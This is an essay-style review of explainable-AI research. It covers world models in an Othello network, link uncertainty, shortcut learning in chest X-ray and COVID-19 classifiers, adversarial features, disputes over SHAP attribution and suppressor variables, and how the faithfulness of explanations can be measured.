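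The network also seems to use something besides the board to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, it often worked out all the legal moves in an earlier layer than it worked out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has a simpler method for crowded boards, where most of the remaining squares are legal. But it still seems to use the board in late positions, since editing the board there changed its predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average.

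Researchers often call such a representation a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) stresses that the map from internal states to world states should be simple. Without that condition, a network could qualify as having a world model of Othello just by storing the moves. The rules determine the board from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the stored moves.

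Othello is unusually well suited to testing this question. A short program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves, so researchers have ground truth about the world as well as about the model. Random games also reflect only the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as a representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. In Othello that process is just the game, but in a hospital it includes the scanner and the staff as well as the disease. A medical network could therefore have an excellent world model in this sense and still track the scanner or the staff instead of the disease.

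Even in games, some categories are harder to check than a board position. Li and colleagues mention that AlphaZero, a program that learned strong chess from built-in rules and self-play, seems to have developed recognisable strategic concepts. The rules of chess settle whether a bishop is on a given square but not whether a strategic concept is a good one, so finding the concept inside the program is only part of the evidence. We would also want to know whether the concept helps predict or win games.

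### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is almost completely transparent. Schelling wanted to know whether mild individual preferences could segregate a neighbourhood. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model shows only that preferences could produce segregation. Nobody knew whether they do so in real cities until researchers studied how people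 choose where to live, and even then the evidence was limited. Sullivan adds that the choice between coins and a particular programming language for running the model makes no difference to this question.

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network for detecting melanoma classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks that the model can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
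- The "deep patient" network predicts future illnesses from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that routine check-ups were the reason, because so many people get the screening test that having had one indicates little. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan regards its patterns as hypotheses for further research.
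- A third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and the figure for women was 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

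*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) describes Sullivan's view as an analogy between machine-learning models and scientific toy models, which show only how something could happen until further evidence connects them to what actually happens. The analogy explains well why accuracy isn't enough. Even if the dating-site network reached 100% accuracy, the hormone theory would be no better supported.

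The melanoma example is less persuasive. Doctors can diagnose melanoma from appearance, which shows that photographs of moles contain the relevant information but not that this network relies on it. The network might, for instance, respond to a ruler that a dermatologist has laid beside a suspicious mole. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she wants people to know at a high level what a model responds to, and she thinks saliency maps can expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. In a later paper, she again emphasises the high-level features a model relies on over its inner details. Her position therefore still requires some inspection, because someone has to find out roughly what a category is to gather evidence that connects it to the world.

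### The hospital instead of the disease

Models trained on chest X-rays can learn categories that don't match disease, even when the medical background is good. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one network only to identify which system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

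This proves that an X-ray contains information about its source, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia would use it. Using it would certainly help, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861, on the same scale as the 1990s pneumonia models, where 0.5 is guessing. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

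The group then assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana, the third system, as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score at the training hospitals went up, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is much better evidence than the identification test alone that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

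Two years later, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 often created the worst case of this problem by taking their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then also separated the positive images from the negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 positive ones, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. They expected their second dataset to reduce the problem because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, though the positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

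Networks trained on either dataset scored about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks scored 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Relabelling the Spanish images by what radiologists could see, instead of by laboratory test, didn't close the gap.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These explanations might be wrong, so the group tested them by editing the images. In one pair, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, which takes the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller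 effects, so the letters mattered a great deal. The network also used other features, since the positive image's score fell only from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of almost 99%.

The group also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which radiologists look for, as well as the letters and borders. The X-rays evidently contained real signs of the disease that a network could learn. X-rays were reasonably well connected to COVID-19, but the categories these particular networks had learned were only weakly connected to it.

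Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, again found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* then tested datasets directly, using detectors for particular shortcuts. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These detectors can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

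These models probably did little harm to patients. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a systematic review found a year into the pandemic.

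### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

Once someone points out the letters on an X-ray, everybody can see them and agree that they aren't a symptom. Other learned categories are hard to check this way because people can't see them.

The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model fail. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks exactly like a dog to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make these errors because they rely on real patterns in the photographs that people don't notice. Many researchers had treated the errors as quirks of the network.

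They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose the correct label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this stays true when an adversary adds the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0

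A useful feature that fails the robustness condition predicts well on ordinary pictures, but tiny changes to a picture can make the feature point to a wrong answer. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so nothing in it favors ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

To test this, the group took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each picture slightly until a trained network put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

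| Training pictures | Accuracy, ten small-photo categories | Accuracy, larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category fixed by the old one (all dogs become cats, for example) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among ten categories would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from ears and tails would have labeled real dogs as cats. The new network must have learned largely from the invisible changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

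In a sense, the new network was only copying the old one, which had learned from correct labels. But it had to do so through the small changes to the pictures, and meaningless noise could hardly have taught it to recognise unaltered dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit such features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one set of weights. Some of the features may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people recognise, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset.

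If a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation in terms of ears and tails will seem plausible but won't describe what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and easy to understand unless people change how they train it.

These features could be real properties of dogs, flukes or artefacts. The experiment makes flukes unlikely, because a fluke wouldn't help with new photographs. Philosophers of science use "artefacts" for regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, red pupils in flash photographs reliably indicate that the picture contains an eye, though hardly anyone has red eyes. People can learn from this pattern if they understand its cause, but otherwise they will get the person's eye colour wrong.

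A pattern can also be real even if people can't perceive it. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings visible to bees but not to humans. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found might be real patterns like these markings, artefacts like the red pupils, or a mix of both. Their accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and would share any artefacts of how people took, selected and compressed them.

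Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. A program that sorts holiday photographs can use any pattern that holds in them, but a biologist who wants to learn about dogs needs to know where the pattern comes from.

### When different models agree

If separately trained models form the same categories, they may all have found something real. Models do agree to some extent. *MetaOthello* notes that researchers have found similar board representations in chess-playing models, and suggests that the recurrence across games, designs and sizes reflects a general property of how such models track hidden states. The invisible image features seem to be shared too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five networks of different designs on pictures altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for that network.

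Agreement of this kind is good evidence that a category isn't a quirk of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran altered pictures in ways that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on those pictures didn't learn to classify ordinary ones. So when a pattern transfers between networks, it is probably in the data.

A category that several models learn may correspond to something in the world, but not to the thing anyone cares about. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 test with two simpler models, and both lost accuracy on the other dataset, as the original network had. Changing the model didn't help because the flaw was in the images they had all learned from. The models agreed because they shared data, like the doctor and the model that used the same blood tests.

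The same data can also fit more than one world. *MetaOthello* trains models on games with different rules, so the same list of moves leads to different boards depending on which rules apply. Two models trained under one set of rules might agree perfectly about the board and both be wrong if the game was played under another.

Agreement between models would be more convincing if they had learned from different sources, with different instruments and different people choosing what to record. The two COVID-19 datasets provide a rough version of this test, and the networks largely failed it. Even success would leave some doubt, because DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one dataset to the other, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. A network trained on American X-rays and one trained on Spanish X-rays could therefore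 agree that a patient has COVID-19 because of how she was standing.

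## Can an explanation be true to the model and true to the world at once?

Correlations like the one between posture and disease in the X-ray collections also make it hard to tell how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP have to divide the credit among the features. Even with only two features, calculating SHAP's Shapley values requires a choice that the final scores don't show.

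### Dividing an output between two features

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Write v(S) for the output one would expect from knowing only the features in the set S. Someone who learns feature 1 first changes their expectation by v(1) − v(none). Someone who already knows feature 2 changes it by v(1,2) − v(2). The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of these two changes:

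φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the two features swapped. The two values always add up to v(1,2) − v(none), so they account for the whole payoff. With more features, the average covers every order of learning them, which requires v for every possible subset. The 46 features in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

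In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) restate Shapley's proof that only his formula meets four conditions: the scores add up to the payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and each player's score in two games combined is the sum of their scores in the separate games.

The proof takes v as given. But a model can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide how to fill it in. Suppose we know only that a patient is 90, and the model also needs a blood pressure. Intervention uses the blood pressures of all the patients in the data, including the 20-year-olds. Conditioning uses only those of patients who match what we know, here other 90-year-olds.

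Suppose a model outputs its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case to be explained, both equal 1. For such features, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the other's value, so conditioning on x₂ = 1 gives an expected output of 0.8.

| | Intervention | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
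| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(1) | 1 | 1 |
| v(2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| v(1,2) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Score of feature 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Conditioning gives 40% of the credit to feature 2, which doesn't appear in the formula. This doesn't violate Shapley's conditions, because feature 2 does contribute to the game by helping a person guess the output. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two choices agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions.

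### The dispute over SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined its scores by conditioning. Their software used intervention instead because it is much easier to compute, and they justified the substitution by assuming the features are independent.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as a mistake to fix, since features in real data are very rarely independent. They wrote software that estimates the conditional distributions, for example by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the case being explained on the known features. They also trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts and sorted them into twelve groups. For one customer, conditioning made one group the biggest reason for a higher risk, while the original software made the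 same group the biggest reason for a lower one.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the original software had been right and that Aas and colleagues had made it worse. They imagine a model that uses only one of two yes/no features, which always have the same value. Conditioning splits the credit equally between the two features, although one has no effect on the model's output.

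Their main argument is that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number entered into the program. Typing in a different age doesn't change the blood pressure field. To find out what the age field does, one should therefore intervene by setting it and letting the other fields vary as they normally would.

Both groups tested their methods against their own definitions of the right answer. Aas and colleagues computed the "true" Shapley values by conditioning. In one test with ten features, the original software had an average error of 1.18 and their best version had 0.20. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, in which they defined a feature's contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. Intervention gives exactly this number. These experiments measure how well each program calculates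 the quantity its group chose, so they can't settle which quantity people should want.

A drawback of intervention is that it creates impossible cases. The mortgage data include each account's highest and lowest balance over a year. Combining one customer's highest balance with another's lowest can produce an account whose lowest balance is above its highest. No such account appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may mean little, but that output still counts towards the score.

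### A bank and a biologist

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both inventors of SHAP, call intervention "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data". They argue that the choice between them should depend on what people want to know.

Their first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set as many as ten of them to their averages, one at a time, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much further when they followed the intervention scores. But the test almost guaranteed this result, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its intervention score. The features also included age, which no applicant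 can change.

In the other case, a biologist wants to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, so it can give no weight to a gene that affects the response. Conditioning spreads credit to the correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 however far down the list they counted.

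They also got this benefit with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Intervention worked about as well with it. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditioning scores took six hours.

In a third analysis, Chen and colleagues used four features, not including body mass index, to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people. Conditioning still resulted in credit for body mass index, because it is correlated with features in the model, such as waist size. They suggest that this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its builders left out, but admit that a simple check of the correlations could do the same.

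### Features that help without being informative

Calling conditioning "true to the data" is too generous, because conditioning can give most of the credit to a feature unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of it.

Suppose a bank wants to predict Y, a customer's ability to repay. It records X₁, the account balance on the day of the application, and X₂, the amount customers have typically spent by that day of the month. All three are deviations from the average. The date is unrelated to a customer's ability to repay, but it affects the balance. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which adds the typical spending back and recovers Y exactly.

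A customer with good finances (Y = 1) applies late in the month (X₂ = 2), so their balance is low (X₁ = −1). The model correctly outputs 1. Intervention attributes −1 to the balance and 2 to the date. To calculate the conditioning values, we can assume Y and X₂ are Gaussian with variance 1. Half the variation in balances then comes from ability to repay, so someone who knows only that the balance is −1 would guess an output of −0.5, and someone who knows only the date would guess 0.

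balance: ½ (−0.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.25

date: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75

So both versions of SHAP give the date more credit than the balance. The date is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease may be equally common in men and women while the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A model that knows a patient's sex can correct for this difference, but a doctor who sees a high importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects disease risk.

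Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a test for diabetes in which patients eat breakfast first. Each gram of carbohydrate raises blood glucose by 0.4 units, and diabetes raises it by 40. By their formulas, the probability of diabetes given a reading of 135 is about 66% after 60 grams of carbohydrate but only 7% after 80 grams, because the bigger breakfast explains more of the reading. A big breakfast therefore gets a negative score, as if it protected people from diabetes.

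Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that rules this out, the statistical association property. A method has it if, whenever the method marks a feature as important, that feature is statistically associated with the target. They list popular methods that lack the property. In the bank example, these methods give the following results for the same customer:

| Method | What it calculates | Balance | Date |
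|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each feature | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | The weights of a simple model fitted near this case | about 1 | about 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from the average customer to this one | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, intervention | Shapley values | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, conditioning | Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Partial dependence plot | A graph of the average output as one feature varies | slope 1 | slope 1 |
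| Permutation importance | The rise in mean squared error after shuffling a feature | 4 | 2 |
| Pixel flipping | The rise in mean squared error after setting a feature to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that brings the output down to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The list also includes layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass an output backwards through a network. For linear models, their scores reduce to the model's weights. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for most of these methods on a similar two-feature problem. They warn that looking only at the top-ranked features typically won't help, and it wouldn't in the bank example, where the date ranks first under both versions of SHAP.

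### Why removal tests and simple models don't help

Many measures of faithfulness remove a feature that looks important and check whether predictions get worse. The bank's predictions do get worse without the date. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 1 if the bank deletes the date from the formula, and to 0.5 if it fits a new model to the balance alone. The test would therefore confirm that the date matters. A model with only the date would have an error of 1, the same as guessing the average for everyone, but removing the date doesn't test that model.

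Even a transparent model can have this problem. The bank's model is a sum of two numbers, and anyone can read its weights. Haufe and colleagues point out that linear models and generalised additive models, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, have the same problem. A graph in an additive model shows what a feature contributes alongside all the others, not whether the feature by itself has any connection with the target. This limits what readers can learn about the world from the simple models that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for important decisions.

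An explanation can satisfy the statistical association property and still be dangerous to act on, as the asthma rule was. Haufe and colleagues accept that the property is necessary but not sufficient.

It may not even be necessary. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, each worth −1 or +1, and Y is their product. Neither feature alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. Read literally, the property rules out marking either feature as important. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that studying one feature at a time isn't enough. This matters in practice because some researchers want explanations in order to find genes that cause disease only in combination.

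### The Pattern methods

Haufe and other colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, which they called Pattern. Instead of reading off a feature's weight, Pattern calculates the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the training data:

score of feature j = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X))

The bank model's output equals Y, so the balance scores 1 and the date scores 0. Pattern works here because it accounts for how the features vary together. Using the data doesn't guarantee success, since SHAP with conditioning also uses it and fails. Pattern can also miss features that matter only together, as it does when it gives both coin flips a score of zero.

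PatternNet and PatternAttribution later extended the idea to deep networks, and PatternGAM extended it to additive models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, which explains single outputs. It fits a simple linear model near the case, as LIME does. It then runs real training cases from the same neighbourhood through that linear model and measures how each feature varies with the result. In a test problem with three features, LIME gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

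To test such methods on a larger scale, researchers build synthetic data in which they know the relevant features. Wilming and colleagues made images by adding together a pattern that depends on the class, a distracting pattern that doesn't, and random noise. Only pixels in the class pattern are associated with the target, so a good explanation should highlight no others. Most of the methods they tried couldn't tell these pixels from suppressors.

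Gjølbye and colleagues used a benchmark of 40,000 small images containing Tetris-like shapes. In some versions they smoothed the background noise, which makes neighbouring pixels correlated. A network can then use background pixels to remove noise from the shape's pixels, so the background pixels act as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the harder tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate over smoothed noise, it did no better than two edge detectors, which highlight outlines without using the model. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans, where the artificial lesions have no sharp edges.

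These results probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the group tuned each method's settings against the known answers, which a hospital with real scans does not have. PatternLocal also needs training cases that resemble the one it explains, and images that are aligned with one another.

Martin and Haufe add causal knowledge. To compute their version of the Shapley value, they observe the feature under study but imagine setting all the others by hand. They are intervening on the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the program's inputs. If someone fixed every customer's balance by hand, the date would no longer help predict ability to repay, so the date scores zero. In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, although the two were positively correlated in the data. The causal version restored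 the positive link.

The causal version has drawbacks. It gives the balance a score of 0.25, so the scores no longer add up to the output of 1, which violates one of Shapley's conditions. It also requires a correct diagram of what causes what, which often only an expert can supply. Its formula uses the target instead of the model's output, so it describes customers or patients more than any particular model.

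### Wrong score or wrong inference?

A defender of SHAP or LIME can reply that the balance and the date both influence the bank's model, so a high score for the date may be faithful to the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish the features that influence a model from those associated with the target. The mistake is to read the date's score as a fact about repayment.

This reply seems right about the model. If a clerk enters the date wrongly, so that X₂ is 5 instead of 2, the output rises from 1 to 4. If the bank opens a branch where customers spend half as fast, balances there follow X₁ = Y − ½X₂, and the old model outputs Y + ½X₂, which would favour people who apply late in the month. Whoever maintains the model needs to know that it relies on the date, and they would not learn this from Pattern's score of zero.

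Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" the date, since its output is independent of it. Both descriptions are true, but they concern different changes. If someone types another date into the program and leaves the balance alone, the output changes. If the customer applies on another date, the balance also changes by the opposite amount, so the output stays the same. An explanation would therefore have to give two scores for this customer, 2 for the date's effect on the program and 0 for its connection with repayment.

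The reply is too quick to blame only readers. The paper that introduced LIME described a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and then decides whether to trust the prediction. To decide, the doctor has to compare what influences the model with what indicates flu. Haufe and colleagues complain that developers rarely say which conclusions their scores support, and the flu example encourages the inference that suppressors make unsafe.

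For someone diagnosing a model's faults, a high score for a feature is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of a fault. The letters on the COVID-19 X-rays were a real shortcut, but a network might respond just as strongly to an image's brightness only because it corrects for brightness. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model prefers men or that it corrects for a test that underrates women.

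Deleting a suspicious feature can make a model worse. If the bank removes the date and retrains, the best model is ½X₁, which equals ½Y − ½X₂. The new model gives customers lower scores for applying late, which the old one did not. The bank would learn more by comparing the outputs for early and late applicants who turned out equally able to repay.

For scientists, a highly ranked gene is at most a candidate for further work. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the genes caused the drug response. Suppressors arise most naturally when the target causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, so the simulation didn't test conditioning on that harder problem. Before paying for laboratory work, a biologist can check whether a gene is associated with the response by itself, at the risk of discarding genes that matter only in combination. Even a gene that is associated with the response may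 not cause it, so the biologist still needs an experiment.

Advice to a loan applicant can fail to change the bank's decision, or it can change the decision without making her better able to repay. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with an output of at least 0, and it rejects a customer with a balance of −1 who applied on an average date. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is to add half a unit to each feature, so a program might advise her to save a little and apply later in the month. But waiting lowers her balance by as much as it raises the date feature, so applying later would not change her output. She could instead borrow one unit from a friend on the day she applies. The bank would then approve the loan, although she would be no better able to repay it. To give advice that works in the real world, the bank has to know how customers' finances respond to what they do.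 Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and others that such advice generally requires complete knowledge of the causal process, which no one can recover from past applications alone.

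## Can faithfulness be measured when nobody knows the right explanation?

The bank's model had only two terms, so it was easy to work out what a score for the date meant. Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network that way, and anyone who could wouldn't need the explanation. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that this is a basic problem for every tool meant to make models transparent.

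### A tool to check the tool

Suppose program A sorts photographs of moles into melanomas and other types, and no doctor can follow its calculations. A second program, P, reports that A relied on the mole's size, shape and colour. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe P. Its heat map or decision tree looks convincing, but P may have left out variables that matter to A. To rule this out, the user would have to show that P is transparent too, presumably with a third program that raises the same doubt. Durán and Jongsma call this the "algorithm regress" in their *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They accept that transparency can contribute to trust but deny that it can overcome opacity.

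Buijsman replies that the argument treats two doubts about P as one. The first is that P might be a black box, which is usually false because explanation tools often involve no machine learning. The second is that P might describe A wrongly, even if everyone understands how P works. This is a real worry for a method like LIME. It is easy to understand how LIME fits a simple model near one case, but much harder to tell how well that model represents the original.

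Buijsman thinks some methods avoid the second doubt because they describe part of a model's behaviour correctly by construction. A counterfactual method finds the smallest change that alters the output, given a stated measure of size. A heat map shows which parts of an image matter to the output, but not why. If it highlights a shovel, people tend to assume the network recognised a shovel, but it may have responded to a colour or an outline.

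His reply works well for counterfactuals. The user can enter the changed case into A and see whether the output changes, without a third program. This test can confirm the main claim, that the change alters the output, but it can't prove that no smaller change would have worked, since the search may have missed one.

He gives heat maps too much credit. A program can calculate a gradient correctly for every pixel, but "this area mattered" is a further claim that people can interpret in several ways. The two versions of SHAP are both correct calculations, but they identify different features as important. So the regress stops, but only for claims precise enough to test by running the model.

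### Comparing explanations with people's

Many researchers never run such a test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. One in three of those papers evaluated its method only with anecdotes, and one in seven ran a study with users.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against evaluating explanations of language-processing models by asking people what the right explanation is. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that rely on the correct answers to the task, since these bring in people's ideas of what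 the model should do. An explanation method should work just as well on a model's mistakes.

Evaluators also shouldn't rely on how well people perform with the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the right outputs more often and make better decisions, even though none of the explanations accurately describes the model's reasoning.

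*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on X-rays showing ten conditions, such as lung lesions and enlarged hearts. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each condition, and a second group outlined the same X-rays to show how closely people agree. All seven methods matched the reference outlines significantly worse than the second group did. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the late layers of a network, was generally the best method. Compared with the radiologists, it did worst on conditions that were small or had complicated shapes.

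The outlines are ground truth about where the disease is, so a poor match could be due to either the network or the map. If a network relied on the letters in the corner of an X-ray, as DeGrave and colleagues found, a faithful map would highlight the letters and get a low score. A program that always highlighted the lungs would probably score higher without using the network. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. Some of the bad maps may have come from networks that had failed to find the disease, or large, obvious lesions may be easier both to diagnose and to outline.

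Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports the conclusion that saliency maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. That seems right whether the networks or the maps were at fault, because a doctor who sees a bright patch far from the lesion knows something has gone wrong but can't tell whether to doubt the diagnosis or the map.

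### Keeping words and deleting words

To test an explanation against the model itself, researchers usually change the input and run the model again. Write s(x) for the score that the model gives to its chosen output on input x, such as the probability of "spam". If an explanation picks out a set R of important words, two measures proposed by Jay DeYoung and colleagues apply:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

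comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means that the chosen words are enough to support the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means that the output gets worse when those words are removed.

Other explanations give every feature a number. For these, Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity. Write φ for the list of numbers and I for a change to the input:

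infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ · I multiplies each feature's number by the change in that feature and adds up the results, which gives the drop in score that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Low infidelity is good because it means the predicted drop is close to the actual one.

Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if an email contains "prize" or "winner", and 0 otherwise. It receives an email that contains both words, and the explanation is "prize". If we keep only "prize", the output is still 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. If we delete "prize", the output is still 1 because "winner" remains, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst possible score for this filter.

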